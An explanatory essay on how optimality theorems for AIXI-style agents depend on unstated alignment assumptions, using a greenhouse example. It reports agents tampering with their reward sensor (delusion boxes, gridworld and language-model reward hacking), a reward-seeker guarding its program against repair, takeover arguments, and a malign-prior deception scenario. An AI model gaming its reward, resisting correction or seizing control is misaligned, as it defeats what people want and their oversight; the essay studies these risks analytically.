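# Hidden Alignment Assumptions in Formal Definitions of Optimal and Self-Improving Agents

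## What the formal definitions promise, and the terms they use

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes actions and receives information in return. Researchers have written mathematical definitions of agents that act as well as possible, or that improve their own program. Two of the best known are AIXI and the Gödel machine. AIXI would earn the highest average score over all the worlds a computer program can describe, with simpler worlds counting for more. The Gödel machine is a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Both definitions come with theorems that use words like "optimal" and "better".

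In the theorems, "optimal" means optimal by a given utility function, a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes, and somebody has to supply the rule. People also use such words about things they care about, and it is easy to confuse the two uses. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want, and a proof that some agent is optimal would go a long way towards solving it if "optimal" meant optimal for people.

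Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate its actions exactly. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as closer to a theory or a formal definition than to an algorithm. Researchers usually study such agents anyway because a theoretical limit is informative. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that extrapolating from today's systems may give a badly wrong picture of superintelligence, whereas the theoretical limit bounds it from above. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not specify how to build a combustion engine.

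Studying idealised agents is also useful for alignment because they make no errors of skill. Such an agent can act on false beliefs, but only those that follow from what its designers wrote in and what it has observed since. So if it does something its designers hate, they should look for the cause in what they wrote.

### An agent in a greenhouse

Suppose a machine tends a greenhouse for a grower who wants edible crops. Once a day, a sensor sends the machine a 1 if it reads the plants as healthy and a 0 otherwise. When the machine waters, weeds and ventilates, the sensor sends a 1 on 80 of 100 days. The machine can also change the sensor's input, for example by putting a photograph of healthy plants in front of it. If it does this instead of tending the plants, the sensor sends a 1 on all 100 days, but the grower gets no crop.

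The standard theory models an agent and its environment as interacting in a loop. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept. In reward-based agents, the percept consists of an observation and a reward number, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of the rewards. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history, including histories that never come up. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets, and whose history is all the data it has ever received or emitted. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still uses essentially the same definitions.

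The agent does not know how the environment will respond, so it needs a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the action. A policy and a belief together fix a probability for every possible future. To rank those futures, the agent also needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each history. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that reward-based agents are the special case in which the utility of a history is the last reward received. The expected utility of a policy is the average utility of the futures it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities.

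If the loop never ends, the sum of utilities can be infinite, and comparing two infinite totals is no help. The usual repair is discounting, which gives later steps less weight. In the most common version each step counts for a fixed fraction γ of the step before it, with γ between 0 and 1:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\rho}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\, u(h_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, ρ the belief, $h_t$ the history after $t$ steps and $u$ the utility function. With γ = 0.99, a 1 every day forever adds up to exactly 100, and a 1 with probability 0.8 each day adds up to an expected 80. So the greenhouse that runs forever has the same two totals as the 100-day one.

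The discount factor γ can determine what the agent does. Suppose the machine must first spend some days working out how to reach the sensor, and receives a reward of 0 on each of them. With γ = 0.99, altering the sensor still earns more discounted reward than tending the plants if the work takes up to 22 days. With γ = 0.9, it earns more only if the work takes one or two days. A machine with a low γ might therefore tend the plants for years only because it gives little weight to later rewards. Genewein and colleagues note that there is no uniquely correct way to weigh near rewards against distant ones in a task without a fixed end, so the designer has to choose.

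### What an optimality theorem establishes

An optimal policy is one whose expected utility no other policy exceeds. Each part of that sentence depends on something the designer supplied. The utility comes from a particular utility function, the expectation from a particular belief, and "no other policy" from a particular set of alternatives. In the greenhouse, changing any one of these changes the answer:

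| Setting | Tending | Altering the sensor | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 80 | 100 | Alter |
| Utility counts days with healthy plants | 80 | 0 | Tend |
| Belief gives altering a 70% chance of working, and only 0s if it fails | 80 | 70 | Tend |
| No available policy can reach the sensor | 80 | – | Tend |

(The second row assumes the sensor is right unless it has been tampered with.) Someone who knows only that the machine acts optimally can't tell whether there will be tomatoes.

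Optimality depends on the utility function even more than the table suggests. Everitt and colleagues observe that every policy is optimal for some utility function. For any given policy, one such function gives full utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. A machine that smashes greenhouse windows is therefore optimal for a utility function that rewards smashing them. Since optimality alone rules out no behaviour, any reassurance has to come from the particular utility function in the theorem.

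Even with the utility function fixed, "optimal" has several meanings. Leike lists eight for reward-based agents. One is earning the highest expected reward in the true environment, which an agent cannot guarantee while it is still learning what that environment is. Another is earning the highest weighted average reward across many possible environments, so which agent counts as optimal depends on the weights. A third, asymptotic optimality, requires only that the agent's expected reward approach the best achievable reward as time goes on. The best achievable reward is measured from the agent's current situation, so a machine that has killed its last seedling and cannot get more can satisfy this condition, because nothing it could do now would earn more.

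All eight definitions take the reward as given. Leike states explicitly that the origin of the reward signal is not a concern of the thesis. That is reasonable for someone studying learning, but it leaves someone else to solve the part of the problem that matters most to the grower.

### Two meanings of improvement

In a theorem, a change is an improvement if it raises expected utility under the stated belief. The grower calls a change an improvement if the greenhouse produces more food. Switching from tending to altering raises the sensor total from 80 to 100 but cuts the harvest to nothing, so it is an improvement only in the first sense.

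An alignment assumption is a premise needed to connect a formal result to what people want. Authors often leave it unstated. In the greenhouse, the obvious candidate is "whenever the sensor sends 1, the plants are healthy". That is roughly true as long as the machine tends the plants, which is presumably why the grower bought the sensor. But an optimality theorem compares all the available policies, so the premise has to hold under every one of them, including those nobody had in mind. A weaker premise would be enough, namely that the policy with the highest sensor total is also one the grower would accept. But checking it requires knowing which policy that is, and with a capable agent the designer usually does not know in advance.

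The definitions leave room for this gap. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes a utility function as typically encoding preferences about states of the world, but its framework assigns utility to histories, which contain only the agent's actions and the percepts it received. The grower's preferences are about plants, so someone has to assume a connection between percepts and plants. Since histories include actions, a designer could assign zero utility to any history in which the machine touches the sensor. That helps to the extent that the designer can list the ways of touching it.

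The small test worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) each have a reward function that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers wanted. In one world, the agent waters tomatoes but can use a bucket to make every plant look watered. The two learning agents tested became quite good at earning the visible reward, but did poorly on the hidden measure in the worlds where the two differ. Leike and colleagues concede that grading an agent on a score it never sees is unfair, but reply that safety-critical situations in the real world are likely to be unfair in the same way. An optimality theorem has the same limitation as these agents because it too covers only the visible reward.

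Newer systems also show the gap, though less clearly. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the same worlds to language models as text. In the tomato world, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden one. The best possible scores are roughly 55 and 15, so the model was far from maximising either. The prompts also did not say what the task was, which matters because in a different world, a boat race, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, although a reasoning version of the model reached 48.42 without instructions. The training results bear more directly on the two meanings of improvement. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the observed reward, the models improved by that measure, but their hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell.

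### Three places to look

An alignment assumption can be part of the utility specification, the assumptions about the environment, or the procedure for judging a change. Distinguishing these matters because fixing one often just moves the difficulty to another.

In the first version of the greenhouse example, the error is in the utility function, because the machine maximises sensor readings when the grower wanted crops. Suppose an engineer replaces that function with one that counts healthy plants. The machine still cannot observe plant health directly, so it must infer it from the readings, using some assumption about how the two are related. If it assumes that a reading of 1 always means a healthy plant, it will calculate that putting a photograph in front of the sensor produces a perfect crop. It will then put up the photograph as before, but the error is now in its assumptions about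 the environment.

Suppose the engineer repairs those too, and lets the machine propose changes to its own program. A gate is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed self-change, whether by proof, test or statistics. If the gate runs each candidate program for 100 days and keeps the one with the higher sensor total, a candidate that alters the sensor wins by 100 to 80, however well the original program understood plants. In an agent that never rewrites itself, the comparison of expected utilities takes the place of the gate.

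*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) makes nearly the same division from the engineering side. It aims for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, each of which requires three components: a safety specification, a world model, and a verifier that checks the system against the specification. The guarantee holds relative to the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise describes the aim of such research as systems guaranteed to meet their specification. Even a perfect verifier would not establish that the specification captures what people want.

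### Consistent and still wrong

Some of the self-improving agents require a proof before they modify themselves. How safe this makes them depends on two properties of the proof system they use.

A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving new statements from them, and a proof is a sequence of statements that a machine can check step by step against those rules. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Consistency is the weaker property, and two axioms are enough to show the difference:

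1. On every day that the sensor sends 1, the plants are healthy.
2. The sensor sends 1 today.

It follows that the plants are healthy today. The two lines cannot produce a contradiction, because both could be true of some greenhouse. But if the photograph is in place and the plants are dead, the conclusion is false. The system is then consistent but unsound. Rechecking the proof will not reveal the problem, because the reasoning is valid and the error is in line 1.

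An inconsistent system would be worse. It proves every statement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, so a gate that relied on one could approve any rewrite. But consistency does not guarantee that everything a system proves is true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If we add the axiom "the original system is inconsistent" to such a system, the enlarged system is still consistent, because the original system could have used any contradiction to prove its own consistency. Yet the new axiom is a false statement about arithmetic.

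## AIXI: the best average score under a chosen prior

AIXI starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to possible worlds before the first percept arrives. It does not prove anything before it acts, so it has no axioms that could be false. But a prior can obey all the laws of probability and still badly mislead an agent, much as a consistent axiom system can prove false statements.

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in a report of March 2000, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a longer account. Optimal behaviour is easy to define when an agent knows how its environment will respond, because the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward. Usually nobody knows this, so Hutter replaced the known environment with a weighted average of all the environments that a computer program can describe.

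### A belief over every computable world

The weights come from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In this theory, a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, is fed random bits from a fair coin. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves a program's weight and shorter programs count for more. The universal prior probability of some data is the chance that the machine's output begins with them.

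To turn this into a belief for an agent, Hutter let the programs read actions and output percepts. Each program is then a possible environment, and the weighted average over all of them is the mixture ξ:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ actions and $e_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ percepts. The sum runs over every program $q$ that outputs exactly those percepts in response to those actions, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits.

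AIXI learns by discarding programs. Suppose a 20-bit program sends the greenhouse machine a 1 every day the machine waters, and a 30-bit program does the same for 30 days and then sends 0s forever. The shorter program starts with 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. Both fit the first 30 days, so the ratio stays the same until the percept on day 31 rules out one of them.

This method predicts well. Solomonoff proved that if the data come from any computable distribution μ, the expected total of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities is finite. For binary data, this total is at most about 0.35 times the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If μ takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected total is at most about 350, however long the data go on.

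### The formula

At step $k$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\,\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is ξ again. It adds up the weights of the programs that fit both the real history and one imagined continuation up to step $m$, the last step the agent plans for. The bracket contains the rewards in that continuation, where $r_k$ is the reward in percept $e_k$.

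The alternating operations turn these products into a plan. Each Σ adds over the percepts that might arrive, and each max picks the best action for the situation the agent would then be in. They alternate because the agent will choose each later action after seeing the percept before it, so its plan needs a branch for every percept. Finally, "arg max" returns the best current action instead of its value. (Dividing by the weight of the history would turn the weights into proper probabilities, but would not change which action wins.)

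Hutter called the theory parameter-free and considered the lifetime $m$ its only significant arbitrary choice, but that choice can matter a great deal. In one of his examples, an agent that works without reward for $s$ days can then take up to $s^2$ days of holiday, each with a reward of 1. With a lifetime of 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. If its lifetime is infinite, another day of work always allows a longer holiday, so it works forever and its total reward is 0.

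AIXI is uncomputable, so Hutter also defined a computable variant, AIXI(t,l), which is limited to programs with length at most l and running time at most t. Its computation time still grows exponentially with l.

### Guarantees and their limits

AIXI earns the highest expected reward under ξ by construction, because its formula selects the actions that achieve it. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. No agent has a higher average reward across environments weighted by the universal prior, though other agents can earn more in some environments. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed essentially the same average as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI is by definition the most intelligent agent under that measure.

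Hutter originally expected a stronger result, that no program could learn or solve tasks significantly faster than AIXI. The 2003 account labels this a claim and gives an example of why it is hard to turn into a theorem. In one world, pressing button 1 on the first step brings a reward of 1 for ever, and pressing button 0 brings 0 for ever. In another world, the buttons have the opposite effects. An agent that does not know which world it is in will get no reward in one of them, whichever button it presses.

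A weaker goal is self-optimisation, in which the agent's average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter showed that if some policy achieves this in every environment in a class, a Bayesian agent whose mixture covers only that class does too. Such classes include repeated games and ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always return to any state. AIXI's mixture covers all computable environments, so the theorem does not show that AIXI self-optimises in these classes.

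Acting is harder than predicting because an agent sees only the results of what it tries. If a lock has a million possible combinations, the right one takes only about 20 bits to describe, but an agent may need 999,999 failed attempts to find it. A predictor facing a sequence of the same complexity makes at most a small multiple of 20 mistakes, because it sees the right answer after every guess. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have done.

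Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This guarantee sounds substantial, and for about twelve years it was one of AIXI's main ones.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language, so the universal prior depends on which universal Turing machine its designer picks. This choice matters little for prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a fixed-length interpreter, so changing machines adds only a bounded number of errors. Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI also depends only slightly on the choice.

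Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad prior can keep an agent away from the evidence against it, because the agent's beliefs affect its actions, which affect the data it gets. A predictor doesn't have this problem, because it receives the same data whatever it believes, and enough data will correct it.

Suppose a greenhouse machine waters at six every morning. It is almost sure that any other watering time will ruin the greenhouse permanently, but gives a small probability to a world where other times work much better:

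| World | Probability | Daily reward for the habit | Daily reward after deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any deviation is fatal | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0 for ever |
| Deviation pays | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Expected | | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The machine waters at six and receives a reward of 0.1. That reward was certain in both worlds, so the probabilities remain 0.99 and 0.01, and the machine makes the same calculation the next morning. The probabilities are still the same after a thousand years. If deviating would have brought more reward, the machine has received a tenth of what it could have, even though it has predicted every reward correctly.

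Leike and Hutter proved that a universal prior can do this for any habit that a program can compute. Their "dogmatic prior" mixes an ordinary universal prior with a large weight on an environment that behaves normally until the agent deviates from the habit, then gives 0 reward forever. The agent keeps to the habit as long as it expects more reward from it than a small threshold, which the designer of the prior can set as low as they like (0.01 a day in the table). AIXI can then guess bits less accurately than a coin flip, because it sticks to a policy that gets only every third one right. Since the habit can be "do nothing", there is a universal prior under which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy possible.

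In another construction, the reference machine scrambles the agent's actions with a random key before passing them to the environment. All keys are equally likely, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward. If only a fixed number of steps count towards the reward, and the key is at least that long, every policy is optimal and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

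Leike and Hutter also showed that Pareto optimality is trivial because every policy has it, including one that smashes greenhouse windows. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment where rewards depend on the first choice on which the two differ. From then on, the agent always receives a reward of 1 if it chose as the policy does, and 0 if it chose as the rival does. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't be at least as good as the policy in every environment. Leike and Hutter conclude that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain".

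These priors are artificial, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines behind them unnatural, but nobody has a good definition of a natural machine. Requiring a short interpreter between the chosen machine and a standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. It would also fail to exclude simple dogmas. With a threshold of 0.01, their dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with only 7 extra bits, and the interpreter in the other direction is short if the habit is simple. An ordinary programming language probably contains no such dogma, but no theorem establishes how large its biases are.

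Waiting for more data is not a complete answer even for prediction. Critics of Solomonoff prediction object that the prior depends on the choice of machine and cannot be computed. The usual replies are that different versions converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these replies are in tension, because the approximations may not converge.

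### Exploration and irreversible mistakes

The obvious fix is to make the agent try actions that look bad under its prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, adds phases of exploration to a Bayesian agent. The agent's average shortfall from the best reward still available then shrinks to zero for any choice of reference machine. Another approach is optimism, in which the agent acts on a favourable hypothesis until the evidence contradicts it.

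Thompson sampling adds exploration by having the agent draw an environment at random according to its current beliefs, act optimally for that environment for a while, and then draw again. Leike's 2016 thesis proves that the agent's expected reward approaches the best available, even in very general environments. In the greenhouse, each draw has a 1% chance of picking the world where deviating brings more reward, so within 300 draws the machine has a 95% chance of having tried another watering time. If it then receives a reward of 1, it can immediately rule out the fatal world.

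But if the fatal world is the real one, the same experiment kills the plants for good. The machine still counts as asymptotically optimal, like the one that killed its last seedling. Leike and Hutter point out this weakness, and also that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike's thesis gets from the long-run guarantee to a bound on total losses by also assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes. For people who live in the agent's environment, this is a demanding alignment assumption.

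The dogmatic prior could also be right. A grower who knows that watering at noon destroys the crop would want that knowledge built into the machine's prior, not tested. Hutter made a similar point in 2003 about a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out. It has no time to learn about recharging, so it needs some built-in abilities. Neither more nor less exploration is safe in general. The designer has to know which mistakes are reversible and put that knowledge into the prior, or else keep the agent in an environment where every mistake is reversible.

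### Agents inside the prior

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that even an ordinary reference machine may produce a prior that works against its users. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) restates the argument in detail. It starts from the fact that the universal prior penalises a program's length but not its running time. A program can therefore simulate an entire universe with little penalty if that universe has simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in it.

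Those beings might work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior for important decisions. They could then simulate those people and make part of their own universe reproduce the data the people see. As long as the program's output matches that data well, the program keeps its weight. Just before a crucial decision, they could change the output to get the decision they want.

Such a program may not be much longer than its competitors. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could specify the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules, along with a starting pattern that gives rise to intelligent life and a way of reading out one cell. Describing the situation of somebody making an important decision with the universal prior might take a million bytes. A program that models our own universe directly also needs that information to pick out the right sensor. The simulated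 beings would aim only at such decisions, so part of the description could follow from their goals.

Some objections have reasonable answers. A program that predicts correctly and then deceives need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because the deception comes from the beings' own plans and needs no extra instruction. Solomonoff's error bound does not rule out the attack, because it limits the total error but not when errors occur, and one false prediction at the right moment might be enough.

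It is harder to explain how the beings would control the output. They cannot observe which part of their universe the program reads out, so any change they make might miss that part, or might stop the output from matching the people's data, which would rule the program out. Xu suggests that they could find the simplest ways of reading out data and send their message through many of them at once. To do this, they would have to know a lot about which reference machine the people use and devote a lot of computing power to universes they will never see.

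Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, takes the argument more seriously after initially rejecting it. The universal prior treats the predictor as outside the world, so it provides no reason to expect data from a robot's sensor. Such data would be less surprising under a hypothesis about beings who target decision-makers. Still, Wyeth lists many conditions that must all hold, including that life evolves early in the simple universe and cares about influencing others, and guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* maintains that the argument depends little on Solomonoff's theory and that a more general one can replace it.

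Nobody has shown that any of this would affect a system that people could build. A limit on running time, for example, would exclude most programs that simulate whole universes, though it would also exclude accurate models of our own. But the argument does call into question an easily missed assumption, that if a short program fits the data, its predictions are not chosen to influence what its user does next.

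### A standard of competence

Researchers now use AIXI mainly as a reference point. Genewein and colleagues place it at the end of a scale that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence, which they define as outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything. They do not try to measure positions on the scale. They suggest that training a large model to predict internet text is a resource-limited approximation of universal prediction. Following AIXI would mean adding explicit planning, and they leave open how far today's AI agents already do this.

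They also write that AIXI automatically solves the problem of when to explore. This is true relative to its prior, but a prior can make exploration never worthwhile, as it does for the machine that waters at six. Elsewhere they acknowledge that the reference machine may matter in practice, and that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for systems meant to be useful in ours. As a remedy, they suggest training on as much data from interesting sources as possible. People would still have to choose that data, and their choice would partly replace the choice of reference machine.

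The theory does not account for the agent being part of its world, because AIXI is uncomputable and so is not part of any environment it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that also predict their own actions.

In 2003, Hutter presented AIXI as the most intelligent "unbiased" agent possible, said that AI systems should be useful to humans, and left it to humans to supply the reward. On this reading, the definition is goal-neutral because it specifies how well an agent could pursue a reward, not what the reward should be. This is a fair reply to the complaint that AIXI has bad goals. "Unbiased" is harder to defend after 2015, because the prior contains a judgement about which worlds are likely and hence about which risks are worth taking. The ways an agent can obtain reward also matter more as it gets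 better at collecting it. Hutter had already noted that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who hand out the reward.

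## AIXI's reward signal and the utility functions proposed to replace it

AIXI's formula adds up the rewards in its percepts, regardless of what produced them. If the grower runs AIXI in the greenhouse and uses the sensor's 1s and 0s as rewards, AIXI will put up the photograph once it has learned that doing so yields a reward of 100 and tending the plants yields only 80.

The grower's alignment assumption was that the reward would track what the grower wanted, whatever the agent did. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about alignment, discusses a person who uses a reward button to get an AI to put an apricot on a plate. The person expects the AI to earn the reward only by doing that, but a sufficiently capable agent could also change what pressing the button does or take over the channel that delivers the reward. The assumption may hold for years with a less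 capable agent because it can do neither, so a good record doesn't show that the same reward will work for a more capable one.

### The delusion box

According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) turned a similar worry into a formal model. It splits the environment into an inner environment, which represents the world the designers care about, and a "delusion box" that observations pass through on their way to the agent. One part of each action affects the inner environment, and the other is a program that the box runs on the observations. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

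Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan as AIXI does but have different utility functions:

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest observation | Yes, to receive a 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal reached, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting the next observation correctly | Yes, to make observations predictable |
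| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Not consistently |

For the reward-seeking agent, the argument takes two lines. Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to there being a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is one and it leaves it alone. Using the box earns at least $P$ per step, because it earns 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone earns at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box once

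$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

and possibly well before. The greenhouse machine averages 0.8 when it tends the plants, so it will use the box by the time it is about 83% sure that it has one.

Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't solve the problem, because Ring and Orseau define the goal-seeking agent's goal in terms of observations, which the box can produce. Suppose the goal is to see a tray of ripe cress, which takes 10 days to grow and one day to fake, and that each day's delay halves the utility. By their formula, the agent will fake the cress if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 512 chance that it has a box.

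Ring and Orseau call these results statements and arguments, and give proofs only where they can. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to consider the box likely. AIXI might never explore that much. With a dogmatic prior that favours tending plants, it could leave the sensor alone forever, and the grower would get a crop only because AIXI was bad at finding reward.

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly because the output of a program it wrote tells it little about the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best choice for a general AI. It would have little reason to deceive itself, but it would also have no reason to produce food and might let half the plants die as an experiment.

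In a second version of the model, the environment can overwrite the agent's program. A reward-seeking agent with a box already has the maximum reward, so it can lose only the ability to keep using the box. Ring and Orseau look at a simple case in which the only other program is a "simpleton" that sets its own reward to 0. In that case, the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its program intact, so a grower who wants to repair the machine is now a threat to it.

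### From tampering to takeover

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that must infer its goal from its rewards. In the greenhouse, the reward might depend on the plants' health or on whatever the sensor sends. Both hypotheses fit the data if nobody has ever interfered with the sensor. They make different predictions for a day with the photograph in place, when the sensor sends a 1. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the goal is the sending of the reward itself, since every reward the agent observes has been sent.

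Michael Cohen lists the argument's six premises in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plain words, they are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment, including about where its reward comes from.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical signal.
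4. It can run an experiment to tell the two hypotheses apart, and the experiment is cheap according to both.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

Under the first four premises, the agent tests the signal and finds that controlling it increases its reward. The fifth implies that some course of action would probably give the agent permanent control of the signal, and the sixth implies that people probably could not stop it.

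Suppose the greenhouse machine can test the sensor hypothesis by putting up the photograph for a day without lasting harm to the plants. If the hypothesis is right, the machine can leave the photograph up and gain 20 over the 100 days. If the hypothesis is wrong, the machine loses at most the 0.8 it would have expected that day. The experiment is therefore worth running if the hypothesis has a probability above about 4%. For a machine that cares only about today's reward, the threshold is 80%. This is why Cohen and colleagues include short planning horizons, often called myopia, among the remedies they discuss.

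Critics mostly object to the first premise, or to what it takes for granted. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* rejects the step from "people trained this system with rewards" to "this system maximises reward". Its author regrets spending thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking because of that step. Training adjusts a system towards behaviour that earned reward, which may produce a system that tries to win at chess without thinking about reward.

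Cohen grants the chess case but responds with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must work out what produces reward in each game and then do that. Cohen expects an agent that has learned this strategy to use it elsewhere too. This is a good argument that a very capable agent must be able to reason about the source of its reward, but a weaker argument that it will pursue reward everywhere, since a player can know about a cheat and still prefer to win without it. AIXI maximises reward by definition, so this objection doesn't apply to it. The dispute is over whether AIXI is a good guide to systems that people train.

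Some of the other premises fail for particular designs. An agent that has seen only chessboards will probably have a strong bias against the signal hypothesis, because a world consisting of a chessboard is much simpler to describe than one containing a computer that stores the game's result. Cohen accepts this, but expects agents that do useful work in the economy to model the physical world. The second premise can fail for agents designed to be pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, or to stay close to what a human would do. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that advanced systems trained to imitate people would threaten humanity with extinction. A pure imitator has no reward to seize, but it can behave only as well as the people it imitates.

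The step from tampering to catastrophe is harder to defend. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. A machine that already gets a 1 every day could still use more energy to protect that reward, since the grower might take down the photograph or the power might fail. A reward maximiser has no other use for its resources, so even a tiny reduction in those risks is worth having if the machine gives up nothing to get it.

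Fighting people to secure its reward might lose the machine a great deal, however. If the machine is 99.9% sure of its reward on each of the 100 days, perfect security would add only 0.1 to its expected total. Fighting for that security makes sense only if the expected loss is less than 0.1, so the machine must be almost certain to win. A longer future increases both the possible gain and the possible loss. The general thesis behind this step is roughly that agents with very different goals will all tend to seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of this thesis establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. The argument that a reward maximiser would tamper with its reward doesn't depend on that thesis and is considerably stronger.

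### Utility computed on a model of the world

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents value observations, and the box controls observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes to compute utility in two steps instead. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, and then computes utility from the state of things in that model:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

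Here $q$ is the most probable model given the history $h$, and $z$ is one possible history of the model's internal states. In the greenhouse, $z$ could include whether each plant is alive, which the machine never observes directly. The sum averages the utility over every internal history that could have produced the readings.

If the machine's model is accurate, it predicts that a photograph will make the sensor send 1s and that untended plants will die. Dead plants lower the utility and the 1s don't raise it, so the machine tends the plants.

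Hibbard demonstrates the idea in a world with three on-off variables. The agent can see two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, which serves as a delusion box. Hibbard proves that once the agent has learned the right model, it will not do this, because its guesses would get worse. One variable takes an unexpected value 1% of the time, so even an agent with a perfect model needs fresh observations to keep guessing well. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would not have this reason to keep observing. Hibbard acknowledges that the paper relies on examples and does not prove a result for a broad class of agents.

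The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function must contain a specification, such as a description or a set of pictures, that the agent will later match to something in the model. In the tiny world, the specification is "the environment variable that the agent does not observe". Hibbard's more realistic example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model. The specification may match nothing, or several things. Hibbard describes specifications as prior assumptions about the environment, and thinks designers will usually be able to make valid ones for agents that act in the physical world.

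A specification can also match the wrong thing. Suppose the grower uses a thousand pictures to specify healthy plants, and the closest match in the machine's model is a category that includes plastic plants. The machine may then fill the greenhouse with plastic plants. It hasn't deceived itself, because it knows they are plastic. A more accurate model would help only if it changed which category the pictures matched.

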